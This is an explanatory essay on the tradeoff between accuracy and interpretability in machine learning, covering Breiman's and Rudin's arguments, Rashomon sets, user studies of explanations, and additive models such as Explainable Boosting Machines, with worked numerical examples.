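# The tradeoff between performance and interpretability in machine learning, and whether one architecture can serve both

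## What performance, interpretability and a tradeoff between them mean

Machine learning is a way of building predictive programs from examples instead of writing their rules by hand. A developer gives a training algorithm a set of past cases, such as patients' measurements and diagnoses, and the algorithm returns a model, a function that turns a new patient's measurements into a predicted diagnosis. Some models are short enough to write on an index card. Others contain millions of numbers, and although anyone with the file can read each number, nobody can tell by looking at them why a patient got a particular prediction. Researchers call these models opaque, or black boxes. Many in the field believe that opaque models predict better, so that choosing a model people can understand means accepting more errors. Whether that is true depends largely on what "performance" and "interpretability"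 mean.

Performance is the easier word. It means how well a model does its task on new data; a model that had merely memorised its training cases would score perfectly on them and might be useless for the next patient. For classification, where the output is a label, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, use the probability of a mistake:

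R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y]

Here h is the model, x is a new case drawn from the same source as the training data, and y is its true label. Computing R(h) exactly would require every possible case, so developers estimate it on examples they kept out of training. Other tasks need other measures, such as how well a model ranks cases, or a loss that grows as the model assigns less probability to the actual outcome.

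Interpretability is the degree to which a given person can follow how a model reaches its outputs, and it depends on what that person needs to know. A loan officer who must justify one refusal needs something different from an engineer looking for a fault across ten thousand cases. Rudin (2018) concludes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that no all-purpose definition is possible. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, Nalepa (2024) reports interviews with 39 people, from three groups with different expertise, about explanations of a model that separates edible from inedible mushrooms. The study concludes that explanations need to be designed around each group's needs.

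Even for one person, "following" a model can mean several things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and step has a meaning a person can grasp, even if the whole is too big to hold in mind.
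- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure, for instance because they can prove that it always settles on a single solution.

A model can be interpretable in one of these senses but not in another. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, has a very well understood training procedure, but with five thousand inputs nobody will work through its calculations by hand. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree (a flow chart of questions) or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Single weights are also harder to interpret than they look. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or immune deficiency.

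### Built-in and after-the-fact explanations

An inherently interpretable model is one whose own structure explains its predictions. Rudin's example is a list of three rules that predicts re-arrest from a person's age and number of past crimes, where the rules are the whole model. A post-hoc explanation describes an opaque model and is produced by a separate method after training. It might be a simpler model that imitates the opaque one, a heat map over an image, or a paragraph of text.

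A post-hoc account can lack faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model actually computes. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. Suppose an opaque model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. A judge who took that rule as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the first model uses race.

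Faithfulness is also different from being convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls the power to convince people plausibility, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Lipton describes a system in which this could easily happen. One model chooses the actions in a game, and another learns to produce verbal explanations by imitating what human players had said about their own play, so nothing in that training makes the explanations reflect how the first model chooses.

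Rudin goes further and argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would be the original model. This seems too strong, because an explanation can leave things out without misstating what it includes. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, add that researchers can test for faithfulness, at least with methods that use a model's internals. They cite a check on heat-map methods by Adebayo and colleagues, which some methods passed and others failed. The faithfulness of a post-hoc explanation therefore has to be tested.

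Built-in explanations avoid that problem, but people can still fail to understand them. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) used the model's architecture, which contains complete information about the model, as one of the explanations in its experiments. Participants who saw the architecture first did no better on the tasks that followed. They were also more likely to correctly understand a chart of the most important inputs than the architecture.

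### Why studies count rules instead of asking people

If interpretability depends on the reader, measuring it requires testing people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a test in which participants answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, to measure simulatability, and questions about how the formula behaves when one variable changes, to measure decomposability. There is no standard protocol for measuring either property.

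Such experiments take time and money and often need ethical approval, so most studies instead count the rules in a list, the nodes in a tree, the inputs with a nonzero weight, or the units in a circuit (a small set of connected units inside a network that carries out one task). *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) accepts these substitutes but considers them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, too many for a user study, and relied on sparsity and tree size. They did not try to rank different kinds of model by interpretability because they saw no consistent and objective way to do it. A tree with ten leaves is presumably easier to read than one with a hundred, but these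 counts don't show whether it is easier to read than a sum of ten terms.

### A famous chart, and an attempt to measure it

The best-known picture of the tradeoff ranks different kinds of model. It appears in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which was launching a programme on explainable AI. The picture plots prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. Deep learning is at the upper left, accurate but hard to explain. Decision trees are at the lower right, and random forests, support vector machines and other families are in between, roughly along a downward-sloping line.

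The chart is a sketch with no units on either axis, and its horizontal axis is labelled "Explainability (notional)". Gunning and Aha also call it notional in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, where they insist that the effectiveness of explanations must be assessed with human users. Rudin reprinted the chart from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA's call for research proposals, and objected that no data had generated it. DARPA's purpose was to solicit methods that would break the pattern by making models more explainable while keeping their performance high. But many later papers contain some version of the chart.

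In *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, a German group (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2021) tested five common algorithms on four datasets and found that users saw the tradeoff as "much less gradual" than in the usual curve. The same four researchers ran a larger follow-up, *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022). Its two tasks were to detect heart disease from 13 measurements on 303 patients and to detect tumours in 3,762 brain scans. About a hundred medical students per task saw each algorithm's natural form of explanation and rated it from 1 to 7, without knowing how accurate the models were.

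| Algorithm | Heart: accuracy | Heart: median rating | Brain: accuracy | Brain: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Random forest (100 trees) | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

The ratings fall into three groups, with trees and forests at the top, linear regression and support vector machines in the middle, and the neural network at the bottom. Linear regression did worse than a decision tree on both accuracy and rating, although textbooks treat it as the most readable model.

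The table also shows which models are on the frontier, meaning that no other model improves performance or interpretability without losing some of the other. On the brain scans, only the random forest and the neural network are on it, because the forest at least equals the other three models on both measures. On the heart data, four of the five models are on it. However, only linear regression's accuracy was statistically distinguishable from the others' on that data, so the tree's apparent ten-point disadvantage against the network may be partly noise, which is hard to know with 303 patients.

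I would not rely on the brain results for the readable models. A rule that always answered "no tumour" would have been right on 55% of those scans, so linear regression did worse than that rule and the tree barely beat it. The forest's high rating also has a simple explanation, since participants did not see all of its trees.

A more serious limitation is that the ratings measure perception, not understanding or performance at work, as Herm and colleagues state. In a second experiment, 98 participants rated explanations added to the same brain-scan network. The network's median rating was 2 with no explanation and 6 with either a highlighted area of the scan or similar scans and their predictions, although its accuracy had not changed. Herm and colleagues chose these explanations without regard to whether they correctly explained the network, so the ratings are evidence about plausibility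 in the sense used above. They are good evidence against a smooth curve in users' perceptions, but they don't show how much anyone understood.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who argue about whether "there is a tradeoff" are often arguing about different things.

One claim concerns the best models that could exist. Let H be all the models under consideration and H_I the interpretable ones among them. Since H_I is part of H, Dziugaite and colleagues observe that

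min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I

The best model of any kind performs at least as well as the best interpretable one, but it is mathematically possible for the two to perform equally well. Rudin thinks they commonly do, or come close, because the set of nearly best models (the Rashomon set) is often large enough to include a simple one.

Another claim is only about the best models that current methods find, since a good readable model might exist but remain undiscovered. Crook and colleagues note that finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They also think some patterns are beyond simple models, as decades of disappointing results from simpler methods on images and language suggest. This inference is reasonable, though a better search algorithm could still prove it wrong for a particular task.

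The tradeoff claim can also be about a fixed amount of data and computing, which is usually what a practitioner faces. Dziugaite and colleagues split a trained model's error into two parts: the error of the best model in its class, and the extra error from having only a finite sample to find that model with. A bigger class lowers the first and tends to raise the second, so the amount of data can determine which class does better on the same task. In an invented example, the best unrestricted model errs on 5% of cases and a small sample adds 6 points, while the best readable model errs on 7% and the sample adds only 2. The readable model then has the lower total error, 9% against 11%. With far more data, the additions might shrink to 1 point for the unrectricted model and half a point for the readable one, and the unrestricted model would have the lower error, 6% against 7.5%.

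Time also affects the tradeoff. Billa and colleagues found that methods which explicitly optimise for sparse structure take significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". Crook and colleagues argue that for some real tasks, more of one quality means less of the other *given the same time*, while extra time may improve both. The best achievable combinations of performance and interpretability therefore depend on the time available. They add, reasonably, that if one team gets months to refine a readable model, another should get months to work out what an opaque one is doing.

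### Joining two models

All of this assumes a choice between one model and another. A different approach is to use two at once and add their outputs:

f(x) = g(x) + r(x)

Here g is the primary model, which makes the first prediction, and r is the correction layer, which adjusts it. What r tries to predict is the residual, the part of the target that remains after subtracting g's output. (In some neural networks the residual is instead the part of an internal signal that a set of named concepts fails to reproduce.)

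For example, a primary model might predict a flat's monthly rent as €300 plus €10 per square metre, a rule anyone can apply. It predicts €800 for a 50-square-metre flat whose real rent is €870, so the residual is €70. A neural network trained on the residuals of many other flats, with the address and the building's age among its inputs, predicts a residual of €60 for this one. The combined prediction is €860, which reduces the error from €70 to €10. A tenant can check how the €800 was calculated, but the €60 comes without an explanation.

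In this form of the design, a transparent primary model has an opaque correction. The other main form reverses these roles. An opaque model predicts €930, and a readable rule subtracts €70 because the flat is on the fifth floor without a lift. The total is again €860, but now the tenant can dispute only the adjustment. This form suits an organisation that already has an opaque model and wants to fix its known faults without replacing it.

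In both versions, the size of the opaque part is a poor guide to its importance. In the first, the readable rule supplies €800 of the €860 prediction, or 93%, but if a subsidy stops at €850, the opaque €60 pushes the prediction over the limit. In both versions, the sum alone also does not determine how much each part contributes, since 800 plus 60 and 0 plus 860 both make 860. Developers have to set the split during training, for example by fitting the readable part first and freezing it, or by penalising large corrections.

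A correction layer and a post-hoc explanation also differ: both add a second model to a first, but only the correction changes the predictions. The readable rule in the rent example therefore describes g faithfully but not f, and presenting it as the reason for the €860 leaves an error of r(x).

Two models can also be combined in ways other than addition. One is to divide the cases, so that a readable model handles those it does well and an opaque model handles the rest. Each prediction is then either fully readable or not readable at all. Another is to have the second model rewrite an accurate model's solution in steps that a person can check. This need not reduce accuracy, but it raises the question of faithfulness again, because steps that correctly justify an answer may not be the steps that produced it.

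## Breiman's claim that accurate models must be complex, and Rudin's reply

The belief in a tradeoff is older than DARPA's chart. Its most influential statement came from Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant and helped develop decision trees. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. He estimated that 98% assumed a simple equation had generated their data, fitted it, and drew conclusions from its weights, often without checking how well it predicted. The other 2% treated the mechanism as unknown and looked for the function that best predicted new cases. Breiman thought prediction was the better test, and that it favoured complicated models.

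Decision trees were Breiman's main example. In the late 1970s he grew a large one to explain delays in criminal cases and showed it to a meeting of Colorado judges. One of its questions singled out a slow district, and on his way out he heard one judge tell another that this confirmed an old suspicion. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. He preferred random forests, which combine the votes of perhaps a hundred trees, each grown with some randomness in how its questions are chosen. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow a hundred trees at once.

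He compared the two methods on ten datasets. These are six of them, with the percentage of test cases that each method got wrong:

| Dataset | Single tree | Forest | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 | 73% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 | 64% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 | 51% |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 | 34% |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 | 4% |

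Breiman concluded that "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". He called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

But the forest's advantage varies widely. It is large for recognising letters and digits, where a careful person would almost always get the answer right. It nearly disappears for diabetes, where even the forest is wrong about a quarter of the time, presumably because the inputs don't determine who has the disease. The glass data fit this pattern less well, but the contrast between character recognition and diabetes matters for Rudin's reply.

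### A scorecard that matched a neural network

The journal printed the paper with comments, including one from Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac, a company that sells credit scores. The company had been building scorecards since the 1960s. A scorecard divides each customer characteristic, such as the number of recent late payments, into ranges and assigns points to each range. The customer's score is the sum of the points, so a scorecard is an additive model, one that sums a separate curve for each input.

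Hoadley had tried to improve on the company's usual scorecards, which had about 15 characteristics. He had 36 available and found that every model with between 27 and 36 of them performed equally well on test data, so he kept the one with 27, which had 162 weights. He then added adjustments for groups of customers, expecting to capture combinations of characteristics that a sum would miss, but none helped. Hoadley's "Fat Scorecard" slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had earlier trained on the same data.

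This result comes from one dataset, without published error rates, and Hoadley said he could not claim it would hold for others. But he also had test samples from one, two and three years later, which is rare, and the Fat Scorecard beat the thinner traditional scorecard on all of them. That comparison slightly weakens his result as evidence against the tradeoff, because going from about 15 characteristics to 27 improved accuracy. Still, added complexity stopped helping well before the model was as complex as the neural network.

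Fair, Isaac's full systems are also more complex than the word "simple" suggests. In Hoadley's simplified account, a shallow tree sorts customers into about ten groups, each with its own scorecard, and the whole system has about 10,000 possible features. A clerk could still calculate one customer's score by adding about a hundred numbers, but nobody would hold all of it in mind.

Breiman answered that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception and that in credit rating interpretability was a secondary goal that could be "finessed". He described a computer scientist who picked stocks with large neural networks, fitted simple trees to the networks' inputs and outputs, and showed clients the trees. "Keeps them happy!" the man said. The trees were post-hoc explanations, and nothing in the story suggests that anyone checked how faithfully they represented the networks.

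Hoadley's joking "Ping-Pong theorem" held that if Breiman saw the performance of Fair, Isaac's best model, he could build a forest that beat it, and that Fair, Isaac could then build a scorecard that beat the forest. Another commenter, Brad Efron, warned that researchers easily put more effort into their exciting new method than into the dull old standard. Both remarks are useful for reading such comparisons, since Breiman had an interest in forests and Rudin's laboratory has one in readable models.

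### What a restriction to readable models costs

The two-part split of error from Dziugaite and colleagues can show when each side would be right. Whether a developer may choose from the whole class H or only from its readable part H_I, suppose the choice falls on the model with the fewest errors on the training data. Call that model ĥ. When the choice is from H, its error on new cases is

R(ĥ) = R\*(H) + [R(ĥ) − R\*(H)]

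R\*(H), the error of the best model in H, is the approximation error, and the bracket is the estimation error. Restricting the choice to H_I can reduce the estimation error because a smaller class has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data. The readable model has the lower total error when this reduction is larger than the increase in approximation error.

The reduction in estimation error depends on the size of the sample. A standard measure of a class's flexibility is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. Straight lines can separate three points on a page in every possible way if the points aren't in a row, but they can't do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. For a class with VC dimension d and a sample of m cases, the upper limit on the estimation error is roughly proportional to √(d/m).

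This invented example adds sample sizes to the earlier figures, in which the best unrestricted model errs on 5% of cases and the best readable one on 7%. The unrestricted class has nine times the VC dimension, so suppose its estimation error is three times as large, at 120/√m percentage points for a sample of size m, against 40/√m for the readable class.

| Training cases | Unrestricted model | Readable model |
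|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 + 6 = 11% | 7 + 2 = 9% |
| 1,600 | 5 + 3 = 8% | 7 + 1 = 8% |
| 10,000 | 5 + 1.2 = 6.2% | 7 + 0.4 = 7.4% |

The readable class is the better choice below 1,600 cases and the worse choice above, so a hospital with 400 patients and one with 10,000 could correctly reach opposite conclusions about the tradeoff.

This calculation can't locate the real crossover, because the theory gives only a worst-case limit on estimation error, and actual errors may be far below it. The example also assumes a fixed two-point gap between the best model in each class. If the gap were zero, the readable class would lose nothing, however much data there was. Rudin essentially argues in reply to Breiman that the gap is close to zero on many problems.

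### Why many good models might include a simple one

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, begins by noting that the simple models in Breiman's comparison were linear equations and trees grown by CART, the method he had published with three colleagues in 1984. A linear model of re-arrest has to make risk rise or fall with age at a constant rate, whereas an additive model can let it fall and then level off. CART picks the question that looks best at each step and never searches for the best tree overall.

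A method that evaluates one split at a time can miss a good tree. Suppose a machine breaks down when exactly one of two switches is on, and all four settings are equally common. A tree that splits on both switches is always right. But splitting on either switch alone leaves the odds of a breakdown at fifty-fifty, so the method has no basis for choosing either split. Breiman's table shows that CART's trees were less accurate than forests, but as Rudin points out, it doesn't show that no good tree existed.

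Rudin's positive argument is that when many models are about equally accurate, we should expect one of them to be simple. She builds on an observation of Breiman's. With 30 variables there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of them, and Breiman noted that many of the resulting equations usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. He took it as a reason to distrust conclusions drawn from simple equations, because equally accurate equations can imply different things about which variables matter.

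Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the idea precise. Let L(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data and f̂ the model with the lowest loss in a class F. For a chosen margin θ, the Rashomon set is

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F. Suppose a class contains 100,000 trees, and the best one misclassifies 20% of the training cases. If 1,000 of the trees misclassify 21% or less, the ratio is 1% for a margin of one percentage point.

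The simplest version of Semenova and colleagues' argument assumes that simple models are drawn at random from a larger set of complex ones. Suppose there are 100,000 complex models, and 1% of them are nearly as good as the best on the whole population. Then 526 simple models are enough to give at least a 99% chance that the best of them has a training error close to the lowest population error among the 100,000. If only 0.1% are that good, 5,156 simple models are needed. Semenova and colleagues call this setup artificial because simple models aren't chosen at random in practice. Short trees, for example, might all be among the less accurate models.

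Their main argument replaces the lottery with geometry. It needs a way to measure how far apart two models' predictions are, and it has these steps:

1. Assume that for every good complex model there is a simple model within some distance δ.
2. Assume that the loss is smooth, so that a small change in predictions makes only a small change in loss.
3. If the Rashomon set is large, balls of radius δ fit inside it, each containing all the models within δ of its centre.
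4. Each ball contains at least one simple model, by the assumption in step 1. That model is inside the Rashomon set, so it is also accurate.
5. If several balls fit without overlapping, each holds a different simple model. The number that fit, called the packing number, is therefore a minimum for how many accurate simple models exist.

The reasoning is valid, but it depends heavily on the assumption about distance. If every good complex model has a simple neighbour, then so does the best one, and when δ is small, smoothness makes that neighbour almost as accurate. So an accurate simple model exists however few good models there are. The benefit of a large Rashomon set is that, when large balls fit inside it, even a crude simple approximation is good enough.

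How crude the approximation has to be depends on the problem. One result that Semenova and colleagues collect covers functions that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid, much like a tree with a set pattern of leaves. With d inputs and N cells, the guaranteed error shrinks as N^(−1/d). Halving it takes twice as many cells with one input, but 2^10, or 1,024, times as many with ten. A tree a thousand times larger would be unreadable. Particular functions can be much easier to approximate than this guarantee implies, and a trained tree can put its leaves where they are needed. Still, the premise that simple models lie close to all the good complex ones is a claim about the data, and Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

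They suggest an indirect check. If several standard methods, such as a random forest, a support vector machine and a linear model, perform about equally well on a dataset, its Rashomon set is probably large, and searching for a readable model is worth the effort.

### How noise could enlarge the set

So far this explains why a large Rashomon set would help, but not why real datasets should have one. Rudin's answer is that outcomes are noisy, meaning partly random even when all the inputs are known. For example, two people with the same age and record may differ in whether they are arrested again because one of them found a job. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains how noise leads to simple models.

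The first step is that noise in the recorded outcomes raises the variance of a model's errors. Suppose a model errs on 10% of cases, and a random 20% of the recorded outcomes are flipped. The model now appears to err on 26% of cases, made up of the 8% where it was wrong and the label stayed the same and the 18% where it was right and the label flipped. For a yes-or-no loss, the variance is the error rate times one minus the error rate, so it rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.

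More variance makes training results less reliable. The main term in Semenova and colleagues' bound on the gap between training error and true error grows with the square root of the variance, so here it would grow by 46%. The analyst then sees a model that does well in training and badly on held-out data, and responds by choosing a simpler class, such as shallower trees. When the researchers simulated this choice on four datasets, the best tree depth fell as they added noise.

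The last step is that simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios. Across 19 datasets, the ratio fell as trees got deeper or linear models used more variables, because the total number of models grew faster than the number of good ones. An analyst who moves to a simpler class therefore chooses from a set with a higher share of good models, some of which may be simpler still.

This path depends on the analyst's decision. The ratio rises partly because the analyst has excluded most of the models in its denominator, which doesn't create any new good ones. A test that kept the model class fixed gives more direct evidence. On 12 datasets, Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels and counted every good tree of limited depth. On average, the count rose as more labels were flipped. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like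 this.

Arithmetic suggests why the count would rise. Take two models that err on 10% and 15% of cases. With 20% of labels flipped, their apparent errors are 26% and 29%. The gap has shrunk from five points to three, so more models fall within a fixed margin of the best one. The effect on the tradeoff depends on the source of the noise. If the randomness is in the world, choosing the worse model adds only three points of error. If clerks typed in the wrong outcomes, the worse model is still five points worse at predicting what happened, and the bad test labels hide part of the difference. Both kinds of noise are common in records about people.

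### Manhole fires in New York

Rudin says she learned the lesson from a project her team started in 2007 to predict which manholes in New York City would catch fire or explode. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground electrical equipment going back to the 1880s. Logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, did at least as well as support vector machines and boosting, which adds up many small models, each trained to reduce the errors of those before it.

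The power company's engineers could read the logistic regression, however, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and redefine the problem. Rudin says the predictions became more accurate as a result. She gives no figures, and it's unclear from her account whether the engineers would have made the same comments if they had been given a good post-hoc explanation of a boosted model.

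The formal account by Dziugaite and colleagues compares two classes of model on the same data, where the best readable model can at most tie with the best model overall. It leaves out cases like the one in New York, where the readable model helped to change the data. If such cases are common, comparisons on a fixed benchmark underrate readable models, because no engineer reads the model partway through and corrects the inputs.

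### Finding the simple model

Proving that an accurate simple model exists would not show us how to find it. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which the readable model is a rule of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. A bank might flag a payment if it is large, foreign and made at night, or if it fits either of two other such descriptions. If RP and NP are different, as is widely conjectured in computer science, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a good rule of this form, even when a perfect one exists.

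An algorithm can get around this by giving up the readable form. Any such rule is equivalent to a long list of requirements, each met when at least one of three conditions holds. The algorithm can treat every possible trio of conditions as a new input and then quickly learn which trios to require. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 40 conditions, counting each input and its opposite, and so 40³ = 64,000 ordered trios. The resulting list can predict as well as the short rule, but a person might have to read thousands of requirements. This method may also need more data, since the theoretical sample size grows with the cube of the number of inputs.

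In this case the tradeoff is entirely between readability and computation. The best readable model is as accurate as any other, but a developer may still end up with an unreadable one because finding the readable one can take too much computation. According to Semenova and colleagues, the NP-hardness mentioned earlier for decision trees can also affect other readable models, including rule lists and linear models with whole-number weights.

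Ordinary data can be easier than the worst case, though. Rudin reports that current methods find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets, and that they can list every good sparse tree for a given dataset. No computer available to Breiman in 1984 could have done this. I think this is the strongest part of her reply as a historical explanation, because it shows how a careful researcher could see a tradeoff that better search methods would reduce. Benchmarks are needed to measure how much they reduce it.

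### Why images and language are different

Rudin argues that simple models can be enough, but she makes an exception for problems without noise. Her example is vision, where chance plays no part in whether a picture contains a chair. She agrees that very complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks.

Estimation error is one reason why such tasks favour large models. Dziugaite and colleagues note that when the best model in a class makes almost no errors, the estimation error can shrink as d/m instead of √(d/m), where d is the flexibility of the class and m is the number of cases. If d is 100 and m is 10,000, that is 1% instead of 10%, ignoring constants. A readable class whose best model still makes many errors does not get this faster rate, so it can have both higher approximation error and higher estimation error than a larger class.

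But noise can't be the whole explanation, because it shrinks the advantage of a better model without making the underlying pattern simple. Language models learn by predicting the next word, which is random in Rudin's sense because the same opening can continue in many ways. Yet large networks predict it far better than any short list of rules. Whether a patient will be alive five years after a chest scan is also noisy, but no one would expect a short rule about individual pixels to predict it.

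A second condition, that each input already means something, seems to matter at least as much. Age and number of past crimes are each informative on their own, whereas a single pixel is not. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, point out that Rudin's earlier statements of her claim include this condition, because they concern structured data with naturally meaningful features. Someone has already turned raw observations into useful features before the simple model is trained. Her case against Breiman is good for such data. But her remark that neural networks "can't" do better on noisy problems goes beyond what the theorems prove.

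### Does choosing a point on the tradeoff require moral values?

Many philosophers think that when the tradeoff is real, the developer must make a moral judgement, because someone has to decide how many wrong diagnoses to accept for the sake of a model people can understand. Grote and Buchholz think that the facts and the model's purpose can often settle the matter. They distinguish epistemic values, which help people form true beliefs, from moral and social ones. They count a tradeoff as genuine only if it is impossible to have both qualities in full and the choice is hard, meaning that each option is better in some relevant way and neither is clearly better overall.

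Sometimes accuracy and interpretability don't conflict. Rudin's list of three rules is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, so a court could adopt the rules without losing accuracy. In other cases the two do conflict, but the choice is easy. AlphaFold, an opaque system from Google DeepMind, predicts protein structures, which researchers treat as hypotheses to check by experiment. Grote and Buchholz argue that prediction is clearly the goal here, so developers should choose the most accurate model. Researchers may later learn which parts of an opaque model matter and build a simpler one that performs nearly as well, although nobody had yet tried this on AlphaFold.

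Their argument works well for these examples, but the AlphaFold case depends on first deciding what the system is for. That decision is uncontroversial when a laboratory will test every important prediction. It is much more contentious when a hospital must choose between a readable model and an opaque one that catches two more cancers in every thousand patients but gives doctors no way to notice its mistakes. The hospital can gather evidence on how often doctors would catch errors with each model. If the opaque model still saves more lives, whether patients are owed a reason for their treatment is a moral question. Grote and Buchholz accept that some cases may have no purely epistemic solution.

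They also observe that nobody has proved that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, whereas there are proofs that certain definitions of fairness conflict with one another. Grote and Buchholz leave out foundation models, the large models that underlie today's chatbots, because these are trained on much of the internet, which makes it hard to tell whether a correct answer reflects a general ability or memory.

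## Additive models against opaque models on tables of data

Rudin's case is strongest for data whose inputs already mean something. Most such data comes in tables, with a row for each patient or loan and a column for each measurement. The readable models that predict best on tables are often additive models, the family that includes Hoadley's scorecard. Several comparisons have found the best additive models about as accurate as the usual opaque models. In 2026, however, a newer kind of opaque model leads the benchmarks by a clear margin.

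### How an additive model makes a prediction

To make a prediction, an additive model reads one value off each variable's curve and adds the values up:

g(E[y | x]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

E[y | x] is the expected outcome for a case with inputs x, β₀ is a starting value shared by all cases, and each f is the curve for one variable. The function g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. If the outcome is a price, g leaves it unchanged. If the outcome is yes or no, with probability p, g is usually the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which keeps the probability between 0 and 1 whatever the sum is.

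A sum of separate curves can't represent an effect that depends on two variables at once, so developers often add a few surfaces of the form f_ij(x_i, x_j). Thirty variables form 435 pairs, and only some can be included. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes a common procedure for selecting them, called FAST, which fits all the single curves first and then repeatedly adds the pair that most reduces the remaining error.

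Here is an invented model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, applied to one patient:

| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.2 |
| Age: 82 | +1.0 |
| Breathing rate: fast | +0.5 |
| Asthma: yes | −0.4 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.1 |
| **Total** | **−1.0** |

A total of −1.0 corresponds to a probability of 27%, compared with 10% from the starting value alone. Without the asthma term, the total would be −0.6 and the risk 35%, so a doctor can see that asthma lowers this model's risk estimate and can ask why.

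The best-known modern additive model is the Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, describe how it fits its curves. In outline:

1. Every curve starts flat, so the model makes the same prediction for everyone.
2. The algorithm computes the residuals and fits a small tree to them, using only the first variable. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to that variable's curve.
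3. It computes the new residuals and does the same with the second variable, then the third, and so on. After the last variable it returns to the first.
4. It stops when further trees no longer improve predictions on held-out data.

An EBM may contain thousands of trees, but each uses only one variable, so the trees for age add up to a single curve that can be plotted. In a random forest or an ordinary boosted model, one tree can split on age, blood pressure and asthma in turn, so its output can't be separated into a curve for each variable. Older additive models used smooth curves called splines, while an EBM's curves have steps, which lets them follow sudden changes in risk.

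Billa and colleagues use Lipton's terms to classify EBMs as decomposable and decision trees as simulatable. "Decomposable" seems right for an EBM with forty curves and several surfaces, since a doctor can inspect any one of its terms but could not hold the whole model in mind.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The most famous example of an additive model exposing a dangerous pattern began in the 1990s, when American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. They compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression reached 0.77.

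Another method in the project learned rules from the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often than others, because doctors knew that pneumonia was dangerous for them and admitted them at once, often directly to intensive care. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

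The researchers could not tell what the neural network had learned about asthma, or whether it contained similar patterns that nobody had thought of. They judged it too risky to use on patients and preferred logistic regression, despite its lower AUC. Testing on held-out patients could not have revealed the problem. Those patients had received the same care as those in the training data, so a model would have scored better by giving people with asthma a low risk.

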